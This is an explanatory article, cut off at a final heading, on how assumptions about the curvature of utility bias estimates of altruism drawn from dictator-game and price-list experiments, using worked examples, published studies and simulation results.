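# Inferring how much an agent cares about others when its attitude to risk is unknown

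## What is being inferred, and from which choices

Economists estimate how much weight a person gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own from choices about whether to accept less so that someone else can have more, such as giving to charity or splitting a windfall with a stranger. An observer sees only which option the person took, and a generous person and a selfish one may take the same option for different reasons. The choice also depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value to the person as the sums grow. That rate affects both how they treat gambles and how readily they give money away, so an observer who guesses it wrongly will usually get the weight wrong too.

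Suppose an agent chooses 7 dollars for itself and 1 dollar for a stranger over a gamble that gives it a 50% chance of 18 dollars and otherwise leaves both with nothing. An observer assumes that the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payout, which here is 9 dollars. The sure option must then be worth at least 9 dollars to the agent. If a is the value the agent places on a stranger's dollar relative to one of its own, then 7 + a ≥ 9. The observer concludes that the agent values a stranger's dollar at least twice as much as its own, which would be remarkably altruistic.

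Suppose another agent cares nothing for strangers and values x dollars at √x. It values the sure option at √7, or 2.65, and the gamble at 0.5 × √18, or 2.12, so it also chooses the sure option. It would prefer any sure sum above 4.50 dollars to this gamble, whether or not a stranger got anything.

The two agents choose differently as soon as the situation changes. If each can have either 8 dollars for itself, or 7 for itself and 1 for a stranger, with no gamble involved, the altruist gives up the dollar and the selfish agent keeps it. Anyone who wants to predict behaviour in new situations, such as a charity planning to match donations, therefore needs the weight and not just a record of past choices. Researchers also use the weight to compare people. In their survey of the field, *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) report that the general population puts a much higher weight on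 others' payoffs than students do. The weight is also needed by a trustee who spends money on someone's behalf, or a machine that learns a person's goals by watching the person act, to work out how much that person would want to go to others.

### Utility, lotteries and curvature

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, and the agent picks the option with the highest utility. Expected utility theory extends this to lotteries, which are options whose outcome depends on chance. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results and ranks lotteries by the total. The figure of 2.12 above is an expected utility, half of √18 plus half of √0.

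Under this theory, an agent whose utilities all doubled, or all rose by 100, would make the same choices. As Wakker (2008) points out in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, the level and unit of utility therefore have no empirical meaning. Curvature does have empirical meaning. It is how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the payoff grows. With square-root utility, a 3-dollar increase from 1 dollar to 4 adds as much utility as a 5-dollar increase from 4 to 9.

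Most empirical work uses a family of curves with a single constant, r, the curvature coefficient:

u(x) = x^(1 − r)/(1 − r)

When r is 0, the curve is a straight line and the agent is risk neutral. When r is 0.5, the curve is the square root, apart from a factor of two that doesn't affect choices. When r is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm is used instead. The value of one more dollar is x^(−r), so each doubling of the payoff cuts that value by 29% when r is 0.5 and by half when r is 1.

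An example from Wakker, about length of life, shows the effect of larger coefficients. Someone faces an even chance of living 50 years or 10. With a coefficient of 0, a certain 30 years would be equally good. With a coefficient of 1 the figure drops to 22.4 years, and with 2 to 16.7. (Wakker writes r for the whole exponent, so his r is 1 minus the coefficient used here.) Economists usually call the coefficient "relative risk aversion". Wakker would prefer they didn't, because in theories other than expected utility a person's attitude to risk depends on how they treat probabilities as well as on the shape of their utility curve.

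To measure the coefficient, experimenters often use a price list, a series of paired options in which one side grows steadily more attractive. A person is roughly indifferent at the row where they switch. In the best-known version, from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher payment is 10% in the top row and rises by 10 percentage points with each row. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer option A four times, then switches to B. Five safe choices imply a coefficient between 0.15 and 0.41, and six imply one between 0.41 and 0.68, a range that includes square-root utility. About two thirds of the subjects made more than four safe choices, although only a few dollars were at stake.

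A wholly selfish agent prefers 7 dollars to an even chance of 18 whenever its coefficient is above roughly 0.27. Some 40% of Holt and Laury's subjects were well above that, having made six or more safe choices. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average coefficient for gains of 0.33. Their coefficient is not quite the same quantity, because it comes from prospect theory, in which people may also distort probabilities. Still, an ordinary amount of curvature is enough to explain why the agent took 7 dollars and 1 for a stranger, even if it cared nothing for the stranger.

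### The weight on another's payoff

The usual experiment for measuring concern for others is the dictator game. One person, the dictator, receives a sum of money and divides it between themselves and a recipient who has no say. When the two are anonymous and play only once, the dictator has nothing to gain by giving. Even so, the average gift is typically around 20% of the money, according to Fehr and Charness.

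In the simplest form of the game, the recipient gets one dollar for every dollar the dictator gives. Later versions vary the price of giving, p, which is the amount the dictator must give up for the recipient to get one dollar. If Y is the money available, s is what the dictator keeps and o is what the recipient gets, then Y = s + p·o. With 10 dollars and a price of 0.5, a dictator who gives up 4 dollars keeps 6, and the recipient gets 8.

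Gauriot, Heger and Slonim (2020), in *Altruism or Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, describe the dictator's preferences with a utility function of two terms:

U(s, o) = (1 − α)·s^(1 − r_s)/(1 − r_s) + α·o^(1 − r_o)/(1 − r_o)

Here α is the altruism weight, a number between 0 and 1, and r_s and r_o are the curvature coefficients for payoffs to self and to the other. Gauriot and colleagues keep both coefficients below 1 so that a payoff of zero has a finite utility. Otherwise an agent with any altruism would never leave the other person with nothing, but real participants in dictator games often do. The relative weight, the a of the opening example, is α divided by 1 − α, so an α of two thirds gives a relative weight of 2.

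The size of a gift depends on the curvature of the dictator's utility as well as on the weight α. A dictator with 10 dollars, a price of 1, an α of one third and square-root utility for both payoffs does best by giving 2 dollars, the typical 20%. With the same α but linear utility for both payoffs, the dictator gives nothing, because each dollar given reduces utility by two thirds of a unit and adds back only one third.

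The meaning of α also depends on the unit of money. This relative weight is the value the agent puts on an extra dollar for the other person, divided by the value it puts on an extra dollar for itself, when each has one dollar. If r_s and r_o are equal, the ratio is the same when each has one cent. If they differ, changing the unit changes α. For example, when r_o is higher than r_s by 0.1, restating all the payoffs in cents multiplies α by about 1.6, although the agent's choices stay the same. An estimate of α is therefore complete only if it includes the unit of money.

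There are good reasons to use different coefficients for the two payoffs. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that someone who gives to relieve hunger may value the hundredth dollar of aid nearly as much as the first, since the need is still there. Someone who gives blood in order to think of themselves as a blood donor gets most of what they want from one visit. Using one coefficient for both payoffs is simpler, and most studies do so, but it can cause large errors in α.

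The model leaves out envy. Because α is never negative, the agent never wants the other person to have less. Fehr and Charness cite a meta-analysis of dictator experiments in which the average weight was 0.39 when the chooser was better off than the other person and −0.27 when the chooser was worse off. The two-term model is therefore better justified when the giver is richer than the recipient, or when the recipient is a charity.

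### What the agent may care about

Altruism usually means concern for the well-being of others. The economist Yves Breitmoser notes that attempts to put this concern into a utility function suggest it is harder than it sounds. The term in o contains the money the other person gets, which is different from their well-being. Gauriot and colleagues deliberately leave the term's interpretation open. It might track the benefit the recipient really gets, the benefit the agent believes the recipient gets, or what the agent thinks would be good for the recipient, whatever the recipient's own view. It might also reflect only the agent's pleasure in giving.

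*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) uses the term warm glow for the pleasure of giving, which is one of several motives for donating, alongside sympathy, guilt and social pressure. A standard dictator game cannot distinguish warm glow from concern for the recipient, because the dictator's gift and the recipient's gain are the same sum. The two motives lead to different choices when someone else gives too. If someone takes a dollar from a donor and passes it to the cause the donor supports, a donor who cares only about the cause will cut their own gift by a full dollar, since that restores the outcome they had chosen, while a donor who enjoys giving will cut it by less.

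In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) used this idea in an experiment that paired each participant with a child whose house had been badly damaged by fire. Participants could pay for books for the child, and the experimenters also contributed a fixed amount. For each dollar moved from the participant to the experimenters' contribution, participants cut their own gifts by 97 cents when that contribution was small and by 82 cents when it was large. Using a model with both motives, they estimated that the warm-glow parameter was on average less than a twentieth of the altruism parameter, and that only 9% of participants gave purely for the warm glow. Helping one identifiable child in distress is a setting that favours altruism, and they do not extend the result to every kind of charity. The distinction matters in practice to a trustee, because a donation made quietly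 on someone's behalf serves a person who cares about the cause but does little for one who wanted to be the giver.

### Imprecise estimates and unidentified parameters

An estimate of α can be uncertain in two different ways. Suppose each row of a price list offers a person a choice between 1 dollar for themselves and a sum for a charity, which rises from row to row. The person keeps the dollar when the charity would get 1.50 and gives it up when the charity would get 2.00. If the observer knows that both utility curves are straight lines, the relative weight must lie between one half and two thirds. This estimate is merely imprecise, since a list with smaller steps would narrow the range.

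Watching the agent in the opening example choose the 7 and the 1 a thousand times would not help the observer, because a selfish agent with square-root utility and a risk-neutral altruist would both make that choice every time. The parameter is not identified. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, explains that a parameter is identified, roughly, if it would be known given unlimited data of the kind at hand, and that this question comes logically before estimation. To identify the parameter here, the observer needs either a different kind of choice or a further assumption. Lewbel adds that identification always requires a model. In the example, the conclusion that a was at least 2 rested on the assumption of risk neutrality, and without it the choice is compatible with any altruism weight from 0 to 1.

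A riskless choice between keeping 8 dollars and keeping 7 with 1 going to a stranger separates a selfish agent from an altruist. It does not settle how altruistic the altruist is, because the answer depends on the shape of the agent's utility curves even when no lottery is involved. An agent that gives up the dollar must have a relative weight of at least 1 if both curves are straight lines, but a weight of 0.18 is enough if both are square roots.

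## Why one gift fits many altruism weights, and which choices tell them apart

A dictator who is free to choose any division will keep giving until one more dollar would cost as much utility as it adds. Giving up a dollar costs (1 − α)·u′(s), where u′(s) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who has s. At a price of giving of p, that dollar becomes 1/p dollars for the recipient. Those dollars add α·v′(o)/p, where v′(o) is the matching value for the recipient's payoff. At the best division the cost equals the gain, so

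α/(1 − α) = p·u′(s)/v′(o)

With power curves, u′(s) is s^(−r_s) and v′(o) is o^(−r_o). Taking logarithms then turns the condition into a sum:

ln p = ln(α/(1 − α)) + r_s·ln s − r_o·ln o

The observer knows p, s and o, and wants to know α, r_s and r_o. Each division gives one equation in these three unknowns, so even a precisely measured gift can't determine α by itself.

### One split, many weights

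Suppose four dictators each have 10 dollars and can give at a price of 1, and each keeps 8 dollars and gives 2. Under the condition, the relative weight is then 2^(r_o)/8^(r_s).

Ann has square-root utility for both payoffs and an α of 0.33. Bob has logarithmic utility for both and an α of 0.20. Cleo's utility flattens faster for her own money (r_s = 0.7) than for the recipient's (r_o = 0.3), and her α is 0.22. Dan's coefficients are the reverse of Cleo's (r_s = 0.3, r_o = 0.7), and his α is 0.47. An observer who knew only that both coefficients lay between 0 and 1 could not rule out any α from 0.11 to 0.67.

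If r_s is high, the ninth and tenth dollars were worth little to the giver, so a small weight on the recipient is enough to explain the gift. If r_o is high, the recipient's second dollar counted for much less than the first, so it takes a larger weight to explain why the giver gave 2 dollars instead of stopping at 1.

The condition holds only when both people end up with something. A dictator who keeps everything reveals only an upper limit on α, which also depends on curvature. If gifts must be in whole dollars and a dictator keeps all $10, their α could be as high as 0.50 if both utility curves are straight lines, 0.26 if both coefficients are 0.3, and 0.14 if both curves are square roots.

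### Larger stakes and changed prices

The table shows what the four dictators would do with more money, and with the original 10 dollars at a lower price. Each pair gives the dollars the dictator keeps and the dollars the recipient gets.

| | r_s | r_o | α | 10 dollars, price 1 | 100 dollars, price 1 | 10 dollars, price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 8 and 2 | 80 and 20 | 6.67 and 6.67 |
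| Bob | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 8 and 2 | 80 and 20 | 8 and 4 |
| Cleo | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 8 and 2 | 35 and 65 | 5.61 and 8.79 |
| Dan | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 8 and 2 | 94 and 6 | 7.40 and 5.21 |

Raising the stakes to 100 dollars separates Cleo and Dan from the others. As both payoffs grow, an extra dollar for Cleo loses value faster than an extra dollar for the recipient, so she gives away a larger share. The reverse is true for Dan, so he gives away a smaller share.

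Ann and Bob, however, make the same choice at 100 dollars and would do so at any stakes. At a price of 1, ln p is zero, so the equation stays true if the logarithm of the relative weight, r_s and r_o all change by the same factor. Bob's coefficients are twice Ann's, and the logarithm of his relative weight (0.25) is twice the logarithm of hers (0.5). Similarly, someone with an r_s of 0.35, an r_o of 0.15 and an α of 0.35 would match Cleo at every budget at this price. Larger stakes at a price of 1 therefore fix only the ratios between these three quantities. The same problem arises at any other single price, except that the relative weight is first divided by that price.

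Ann and Bob choose differently when the price of giving changes. At a price of 0.5, Ann spends 3.33 dollars on giving instead of 2, and she and the recipient each end up with 6.67. Bob still spends 2 dollars, so the recipient gets 4. With logarithmic utility for both payoffs, a dictator spends a share α of the budget on giving at every price.

Ann's three choices in the table are enough to recover all her parameters:

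- She divides 10 and 100 dollars in the same proportion, so r_s equals r_o.
- At a price of 0.5 she chooses equal payoffs. The two curvature terms then cancel, leaving ln 0.5 = ln(α/(1 − α)), so her α is one third.
- Putting that into the equation for 8 and 2 gives 0 = ln 0.5 + r·ln 4, so her coefficient is 0.5.

The middle step works for anyone whose two coefficients are equal. Their relative weight is the price at which they would choose equal payoffs, so the observer doesn't need to know how large the shared coefficient is. For Bob that price is 0.25, at which he and the recipient would get 8 dollars each. For someone like Cleo, the price depends on the size of the payoffs. She would choose 1 dollar each at a price of 0.29 and 8 dollars each at a price of 0.66.

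Changing the price while holding the budget fixed is not always enough to measure α. With 10 dollars, Bob and someone with an r_o of 1, an r_s of 0.5 and an α of 0.41, twice Bob's, both keep 8 at every price. With 100 dollars, Bob would keep 80 and the other person 93. An experiment to measure α should therefore vary both the price and the budget.

### Experiments that vary the price

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had 176 economics students play a series of dictator games. In each game, a student split 40 to 100 tokens with another person. A token was worth 1 to 4 points, depending on the game and on who received it, and each point was worth 10 cents. Most students made eight choices, at prices of giving from 1/3 to 3. Those in the last session made eleven, at prices from 1/4 to 4.

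When the price of giving was 1, students gave away 23% of the money on average. In the last session, they spent 37% of their tokens on giving when the price was 0.25 and 9% when it was 4.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) tests whether a person's choices are consistent with one another. Someone fails it if, for example, they choose one division when they could have had another, and later choose the other division when the first was available with money to spare. Only 18 of the 176 students broke this axiom or either of two related ones, and most of the violations were trivial. Some utility function therefore fits nearly every student's choices, but the test doesn't identify which one, and Ann and Bob would both pass it.

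To estimate a particular function, Andreoni and Miller used the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

U(s, o) = [(1 − α)·s^ρ + α·o^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Their own weight is the one on the giver's payoff, so α here is 1 minus theirs. Gauriot and colleagues prove that this function leads to the same divisions as the two-term utility function with r_s and r_o both equal to 1 − ρ. In other words, the CES form assumes equal curvature. The ratio of the recipient's payoff to the giver's is then

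o/s = (relative weight/p)^(1/r)

A 1% fall in the price raises this ratio by about 1/r percent. We can therefore infer r from how a person responds to price, and then infer α from r and the size of the gift.

Some students followed rules simple enough to describe without a formula, and their choices give only limited information about α. Forty kept everything. Another 25 always gave both people equal payoffs, which corresponds to an infinitely high coefficient. Any α strictly between 0 and 1 then produces the same choices, so varying the price cannot reveal the weight. A further 11 gave all the tokens to whoever would get more from them, which fits straight-line utility. Because they gave everything at a price of 0.5 and nothing at a price of 2, their choices show only that their relative weight was between 0.5 and 2.

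Andreoni and Miller grouped the remaining students by which of these rules they followed most closely, and estimated one function for each group. Students who tended to equalise payoffs had an α of 0.35 and a coefficient of 1.35. Those who tended to maximise the total had a higher α, 0.42, and a coefficient of 0.33. Yet at a price of 1 the estimates imply that the equalisers give 38% of the money and the maximisers only 28%, so an observer who judged altruism by gifts at that price would wrongly conclude that the equalisers were more altruistic. At a price of 0.5 the maximisers spend more of the budget on giving, 62% compared with 34% for the equalisers.

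Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected enough choices to estimate the CES form for each person. Each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates saw 50 budget lines and clicked on the division they wanted. A computer drew the lines at random, so both prices and budgets varied widely. With so many choices, all but 8 people were inconsistent at least once, as measured by violations of GARP, and those 8 were among the people who always kept everything. Most of the others came close to consistency.

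Fisman and colleagues set aside people who were almost wholly selfish and those whose choices were too erratic, which left estimates for 45 participants. The coefficient was between 0.1 and 0.9 for 22 of them. Another 14 had coefficients clearly above 1, though not extremely high, which means they spent less on giving when it became cheaper.

One participant had an α of 0.34 and a coefficient of 6.4, and another had an α of 0.49 and a coefficient of 1. According to these estimates, at a price of 1 the first would spend 47% of the budget on giving and the second 49%, a difference that would be easy to miss. At a price of 0.5, the first would spend 33% and the second would still spend 49%.

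Across participants, higher coefficients tended to go with lower altruism weights. This may reflect people's real preferences, but estimation errors could produce the same pattern. When someone gives less than half at a price of 1, more curvature with a lower weight explains the gift as well as less curvature with a higher weight.

### Is equal curvature a reasonable assumption?

Both experiments varied the price and the budget, so in principle their data could have revealed separate coefficients for the two payoffs, but the CES form rules them out. In *Welfare-Based Altruism*, Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2018) give a reason to accept the form by proving that it follows from a short list of axioms. One of these, which they call scaling invariance, is that multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the person's ranking of the options unchanged. Ann and Bob satisfy this axiom because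 they divide 100 dollars in the same proportion as 10, but Cleo and Dan violate it.

Breitmoser and Vorjohann support scaling invariance with meta-analyses in which the size of the stakes has little effect on behaviour in dictator games and similar experiments. The averages from Andreoni and Miller fit this too. At a price of 1, students gave away about 24% of 6 dollars and 23% of 10 dollars. Cleo's share given would have risen from 12% to 20%, and Dan's would have fallen from 26% to 20%. But 6 to 10 dollars is a narrow range, and opposite changes by people like Cleo and people like Dan can cancel out in an average. The evidence makes equal curvature a fair starting point for a group in a small-stakes experiment, but it is much weaker support for assuming equal curvature in one person, or in someone deciding what to do with their savings.

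Researchers can drop the assumption if they have enough data. Gauriot and colleagues simulated 60 dictators who each made 50 noisy choices on random budget lines, much like those Fisman and colleagues used. When they estimated r_s, r_o and α together, they recovered all three without bias. A standard test wrongly rejected the true α in 5% of trials, the intended rate. Gauriot and colleagues expect real choices to be harder to work with, and in 2020 they knew of no study that had estimated all three parameters. One remedy they propose is to measure curvature separately, with tasks such as choices between lotteries.

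### Choices between everything and nothing

Some experiments use a price list in which one person gets all the money in every option. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, asked 100 Stanford undergraduates to choose between 10 dollars for themselves and a sum for the American Red Cross that rose from 0 to 30 dollars in steps of 2. Of the 57 people whose switching point the list could locate, half needed the charity to get 16 dollars or more before they would give up their 10. Another 42 never gave it up, even for 30. (One person switched back and forth.)

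If x dollars for oneself is exactly as good as z dollars for the other, then

(1 − α)·x^(1 − r_s)/(1 − r_s) = α·z^(1 − r_o)/(1 − r_o)

Suppose someone values 2 dollars for the other person as much as 1 dollar for themselves, whatever the scale. The constant ratio shows that the two coefficients are equal, but not how large they are. α is 0.33 if the shared coefficient is 0, 0.41 if it is 0.5, and 0.47 if it is 0.8.

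Adding more rows or larger sums to the list would not help. On a graph of ln z against ln x, the answers lie on a straight line with slope (1 − r_s)/(1 − r_o). Such a list therefore determines only the line's slope and height, which are not enough to find the three unknowns α, r_s and r_o. For example, raising both sides of the equation to the same power changes α and the coefficients but leaves every answer on the list the same.

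For the median of 16 dollars in Exley's experiment, shared coefficients of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 imply an α of 0.38, 0.44 and 0.48 respectively. The uncertainty is larger for the people who never switched, who kept 10 dollars even when the charity could have had 30. That choice looks selfish, and with linear utility their α would be at most 0.25. With a shared coefficient of 0.8, it could be as high as 0.45, which is nearly as much weight as they put on their own payoff.

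Lists become more useful when combined with a division, and neither requires a lottery. A division depends on the value of one more dollar to each person, while an all-or-nothing choice depends on the value of the whole sum, so curvature affects them differently. A higher shared coefficient implies a lower α for someone who keeps 8 dollars and gives 2, but a higher α for someone who treats 2 dollars for the other as equal to 1 for themselves. If one person makes both choices and the coefficient is shared, it must be one third, and α must be 0.39. If the coefficients may differ, a second answer from the list, at a different sum, usually provides the missing equation.

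### Checking for equal curvature with a price list

Gauriot and colleagues propose a simpler method than estimating every parameter, adapted from Exley's list. The researcher finds the sums o₁, o₂ and o₃ for the other person that a participant considers exactly as good as 1, 2 and 3 dollars for themselves. The researcher then uses these sums to check whether r_s and r_o are equal and, if not, to put a limit on α.

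The check comes from solving the indifference condition for z, which shows that the matching sum grows in proportion to x^((1 − r_s)/(1 − r_o)). If the coefficients are equal, the exponent is 1, so o₂ is twice o₁ and o₃ is three times o₁. If r_s is greater than r_o, the exponent is below 1 and o₂ is less than twice o₁. If r_s is smaller than r_o, o₂ is more than twice o₁. Gauriot and colleagues list these three cases correctly, but their sentence summarizing the method wrongly links slower growth in the other's sums to an r_s below r_o. Slower growth means that r_s is above r_o.

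A more serious problem is that the proposed limit on α does not hold in general. According to Gauriot and colleagues, when the other's sums grow more slowly than one's own, an α estimated by assuming equal curvature is an upper limit on the true α. They did find an overestimate in this case in their simulations with varied prices.

A person with Cleo's coefficients, 0.7 and 0.3, might consider 2 dollars for the other as good as 1 for themselves. Their o₂ is then 2.69, well short of 4, so the check correctly indicates that r_s is greater than r_o. Their true α is 0.59, but fitting a single shared coefficient between 0 and 1 to any of their three answers gives an α between 0.33 and 0.50, so even the supposed upper limit of 0.50 is too low.

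Restating the same answers in cents changes the true α to 0.19, while the estimates that assume equal curvature stay between 0.33 and 0.50. Those estimates are now too high, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. The list can therefore test whether the coefficients are equal, but whether the estimate of α is too high or too low may depend on the unit of money.

### Units of money and rates of exchange

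The choice of unit matters more the further apart r_s and r_o are, because switching from dollars to cents multiplies the relative weight, α/(1 − α), by 100^(r_o − r_s). If r_s is 0.7 and r_o is 0.3, an α of 0.5 in dollars becomes 0.14 in cents.

Research on loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more heavily than gains, raises a similar concern about units. Köbberling and Wakker (2005), in *An Index of Loss Aversion*, propose a measure that does not depend on the unit of payment. For altruism, a natural choice is the rate at which the agent would exchange its own dollars for the other's at a stated allocation:

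rate = (α/(1 − α))·s^(r_s)/o^(r_o)

For small changes, this rate is the number of its own dollars the agent would give up per dollar the other gains. With coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and an α of 0.5 in dollars, the rate is 3.48 when the agent has 8 dollars and the other has 2. If the amounts are measured in cents instead and α is about 0.14, the rate is still 3.48.

The rate is also closer to what an observer sees. At the division a dictator chooses, it equals the price of giving, so Ann, Bob, Cleo and Dan all have a rate of 1 at 8 and 2, whatever their curvature. On a graph of the two payoffs, the rate gives the slope of an indifference curve, a line joining divisions the person likes equally. Fisman and colleagues drew bounds around such curves for several participants without any formula for utility. They relied on each person's choices being consistent, and assumed that more money for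 either person is better and that the curves never bow away from the origin. The bounds were fairly tight where a person's choices were nearly consistent and the budget lines crossed often.

A rate measured at one allocation may not hold at another. If each person has 5 dollars, the rate is 0.55 for Cleo, 0.50 for Ann, 0.46 for Dan and 0.25 for Bob. Cleo would give up the most for the recipient at this allocation, although her α is less than half of Dan's. If each person has 1 dollar instead, Dan's rate is 0.87 and Cleo's is 0.29.

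Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2008), in *Revealed Altruism*, developed a theory of preferences over one's own and others' payoffs that needs no formula for utility. It includes a partial ordering of these preferences, called "more altruistic than", which leaves some pairs of people unranked. A complete ranking may not be possible, because who is more generous can depend on how much money people have. Judged by their rates of exchange, Dan is more generous than Cleo when both people have 1 dollar, but less generous when both have 5.

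## How far the estimate goes wrong when curvature is assumed

Gauriot and colleagues list 21 studies that estimated altruism or compared it between groups, and 19 of them assume that r_s and r_o are equal. Several of the 19 never write down a utility function, but Gauriot and colleagues argue that they make the assumption implicitly. The other two assume that utility is linear in one's own payoff.

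If the assumption about curvature is false for the people in the experiment, the model is misspecified and the estimate of α may be wrong. Researchers can't check the estimate against a real person's true α, because they don't know it. In a simulation, they can choose the preferences, including α, generate choices from them, and see whether the usual method recovers the α they chose.

### Simulated givers with a known weight

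In the simulations by Gauriot and colleagues, all 60 dictators had an α of 0.5 and the same pair of curvature coefficients, each between 0 and 0.9. Each dictator faced 50 budgets, for a total of 3,000 decisions. For each budget, the computer picked one of the two people at random and drew the most that person could receive, between 50 and 85 units of money. It then drew the other person's maximum, between 5 and 85. The price of giving could therefore range from about 0.06 to 17.

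Each budget offered 51 evenly spaced divisions, from giving everything away to keeping it all. The dictators chose with some random error. The probability of choosing a division was proportional to e^(U/μ), where U is its utility and μ, the amount of error, was between 0.8 and 1.2. When μ is 1 and one division is worth one unit of utility less than another, a dictator chooses it 37% as often as the other.

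Gauriot and colleagues then fitted a model with one shared coefficient to the 3,000 choices to find the values of α and r that made them most probable. They did this 1,000 times for each pair of coefficients, with new budgets and new errors each time, and averaged the results.

When the true coefficients were equal, the average estimate of α was correct. When r_s was 0.7 and r_o was 0.3, it was 47.5% too high, or about 0.74 instead of 0.5, so a dictator's true relative weight of 1 appeared to be 2.8. When r_s was 0.1 and r_o was 0.3, the estimate was 29.2% too low, or about 0.35, so a true relative weight of 1 appeared to be 0.55. Coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 are realistic for at least some people, since an experiment by Chakravarty and colleagues produced estimates of 0.69 for people's own money and 0.25 for other people's.

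The method generally overestimates α when r_s is greater than r_o and underestimates it when r_s is smaller. The same pattern appeared when Gauriot and colleagues set the true α to 0.25 or 0.75. They state the pattern correctly in their formal result but reverse the second inequality in the sentence leading up to it.

### Why curvature looks like generosity

Consider a dictator with an α of 0.5, an r_s of 0.7 and an r_o of 0.3, at a division where each person has 20 units. One more unit for the dictator is worth 12% of what it would be worth at a payoff of 1, and one more unit for the recipient is worth 41%. The dictator would therefore give up 3.3 units for the recipient to gain one, and would choose equal payoffs of 20 at that rate of exchange.

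In a model with equal curvature, only a relative weight of 3.3, or an α of 0.77, can explain that choice. If the dictator chose equal payoffs of 10, the price would be 2.5 and the implied α 0.72. A single estimate has to fit budgets of many sizes, and the average of 0.74 lies between these two figures. The dictator gives readily because their own money has lost much of its value to them. The model doesn't allow for this difference between the two people, so the fit produces a higher α instead.

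The same calculation works in the other direction. If r_s is 0.1 and r_o is 0.3, the dictator would choose equal payoffs of 20 only at a price of 0.55. This implies an α of 0.35, which matches the simulation.

This suggests a rule of thumb for a true α of 0.5:

estimated relative weight ≈ x^(r_s − r_o)

Here x is a typical payoff in the experiment. In the simulations that assume equal curvature when the coefficients differ, values of x between about 11 and 22 reproduce the reported estimates.

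### Small errors, confident conclusions

Researchers often want to test a hypothesis about α as well as estimate it. The standard test should reject a true hypothesis in 5% of trials. With r_o at 0.3, it rejected the true α of 0.5 in 5.9% of trials when r_s was also 0.3, in 91.4% when r_s was 0.31, and in every trial when r_s was 0.32.

These rejection rates are a poor guide to the size of the error. An r_s of 0.31 moves the estimate of α only from 0.50 to about 0.51, by the rule of thumb. The test rejects the truth so often because 3,000 choices by 60 identical dictators make the estimate extremely precise. Real participants differ from one another, which widens the margin of error, so a shift of 0.01 would matter much less in a real experiment of the same size.

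A larger mismatch can make a false hypothesis look true. When r_s was 0.169 and r_o was 0.3, the test rejected the false value α = 0.4 in only 5.5% of trials, about as often as it should reject the true value. Recruiting more participants would not help, because the estimate would converge on 0.4.

Assuming that utility is linear in one's own payoff can produce even larger errors. DellaVigna and colleagues made this assumption in the two exceptions on the list, both field studies of charitable giving. In simulations with an r_s of 0.7 and an r_o of 0.3, the assumption raised the average estimate of α to 0.94, which is 88% too high and corresponds to a relative weight of nearly 16. Even with an r_s of 0.293, the test almost never rejected an α of 0.8. The estimates were unbiased only when the dictators' utility was linear in their own payoffs.

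### Groups that differ only in curvature

An error in α can mislead even a researcher who only wants to know which of two groups is more altruistic. The comparison would still be sound if the method overestimated everyone's α by the same amount, but the error depends on curvature, which may differ between groups. Gauriot and colleagues simulated three comparisons, each between two groups with a true α of 0.5, and again fitted a model with equal curvature.

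| Group | r_s | r_o | True α | Estimated α | Estimated shared coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Women | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Pure altruists | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Warm-glow givers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Given 20 dollars beforehand | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Given nothing beforehand | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

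In all three comparisons, the test rejected the hypothesis of equal altruism in every trial.

The men and women differ only in the curvature of utility over their own payoffs. But a researcher would conclude that the women value another person's money more than twice as much as their own, and that the men value it just over a quarter as much. The fitted coefficients also imply that the men respond about twice as strongly to the price of giving. Among the real experiments that Gauriot and colleagues list, one by Andreoni and Vesterlund found that men were more sensitive to the price, while one by Cox and Deck found that women were more sensitive.

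The coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 are close to the 0.06 for men and 0.91 for women that Gauriot and colleagues obtained by reanalysing an earlier experiment with lotteries. Many experiments find women more averse to risk than men, but some find no difference, and a gap between 0.1 and 0.9 is very large. With a smaller gap, such as 0.5 for men and 0.6 for women, the rule of thumb suggests estimates of about 0.43 and 0.50. The simulation therefore shows that curvature could account for a reported gender difference in altruism, but not that it accounts for any particular one.

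Assuming that utility is linear in one's own payoff makes both the men and the women look more altruistic than they are, with estimates of 0.59 for the men and 0.95 for the women. DellaVigna and colleagues used a model of this type and concluded that women were more altruistic. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that the assumption may have produced that difference.

In the comparison of motives, the groups differ only in r_o, which is low for the pure altruists and high for the warm-glow givers, as in the earlier examples of hunger relief and blood donation. Gauriot and colleagues chose these values for illustration and report that the result does not depend on the exact numbers. They leave open whether warm-glow givers in fact have a higher or lower α than pure altruists. The simulation cannot test this because it gives both groups the same α.

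The 20 dollars in the last comparison make an extra dollar worth less to the dictators who receive them, even though everyone has the same preferences. A dictator who receives 20 dollars and keeps 16 more has 36 in total. With a coefficient of 0.6, one more dollar is worth 39% less to this dictator than to one who has only the 16. Dictators who receive the 20 dollars therefore give more, and a researcher who ignores that money attributes the extra giving to altruism. When Gauriot and colleagues included the money in the model, the test rejected equal altruism in only 5% of trials, as it should.

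### Assuming the weight instead of the curvature

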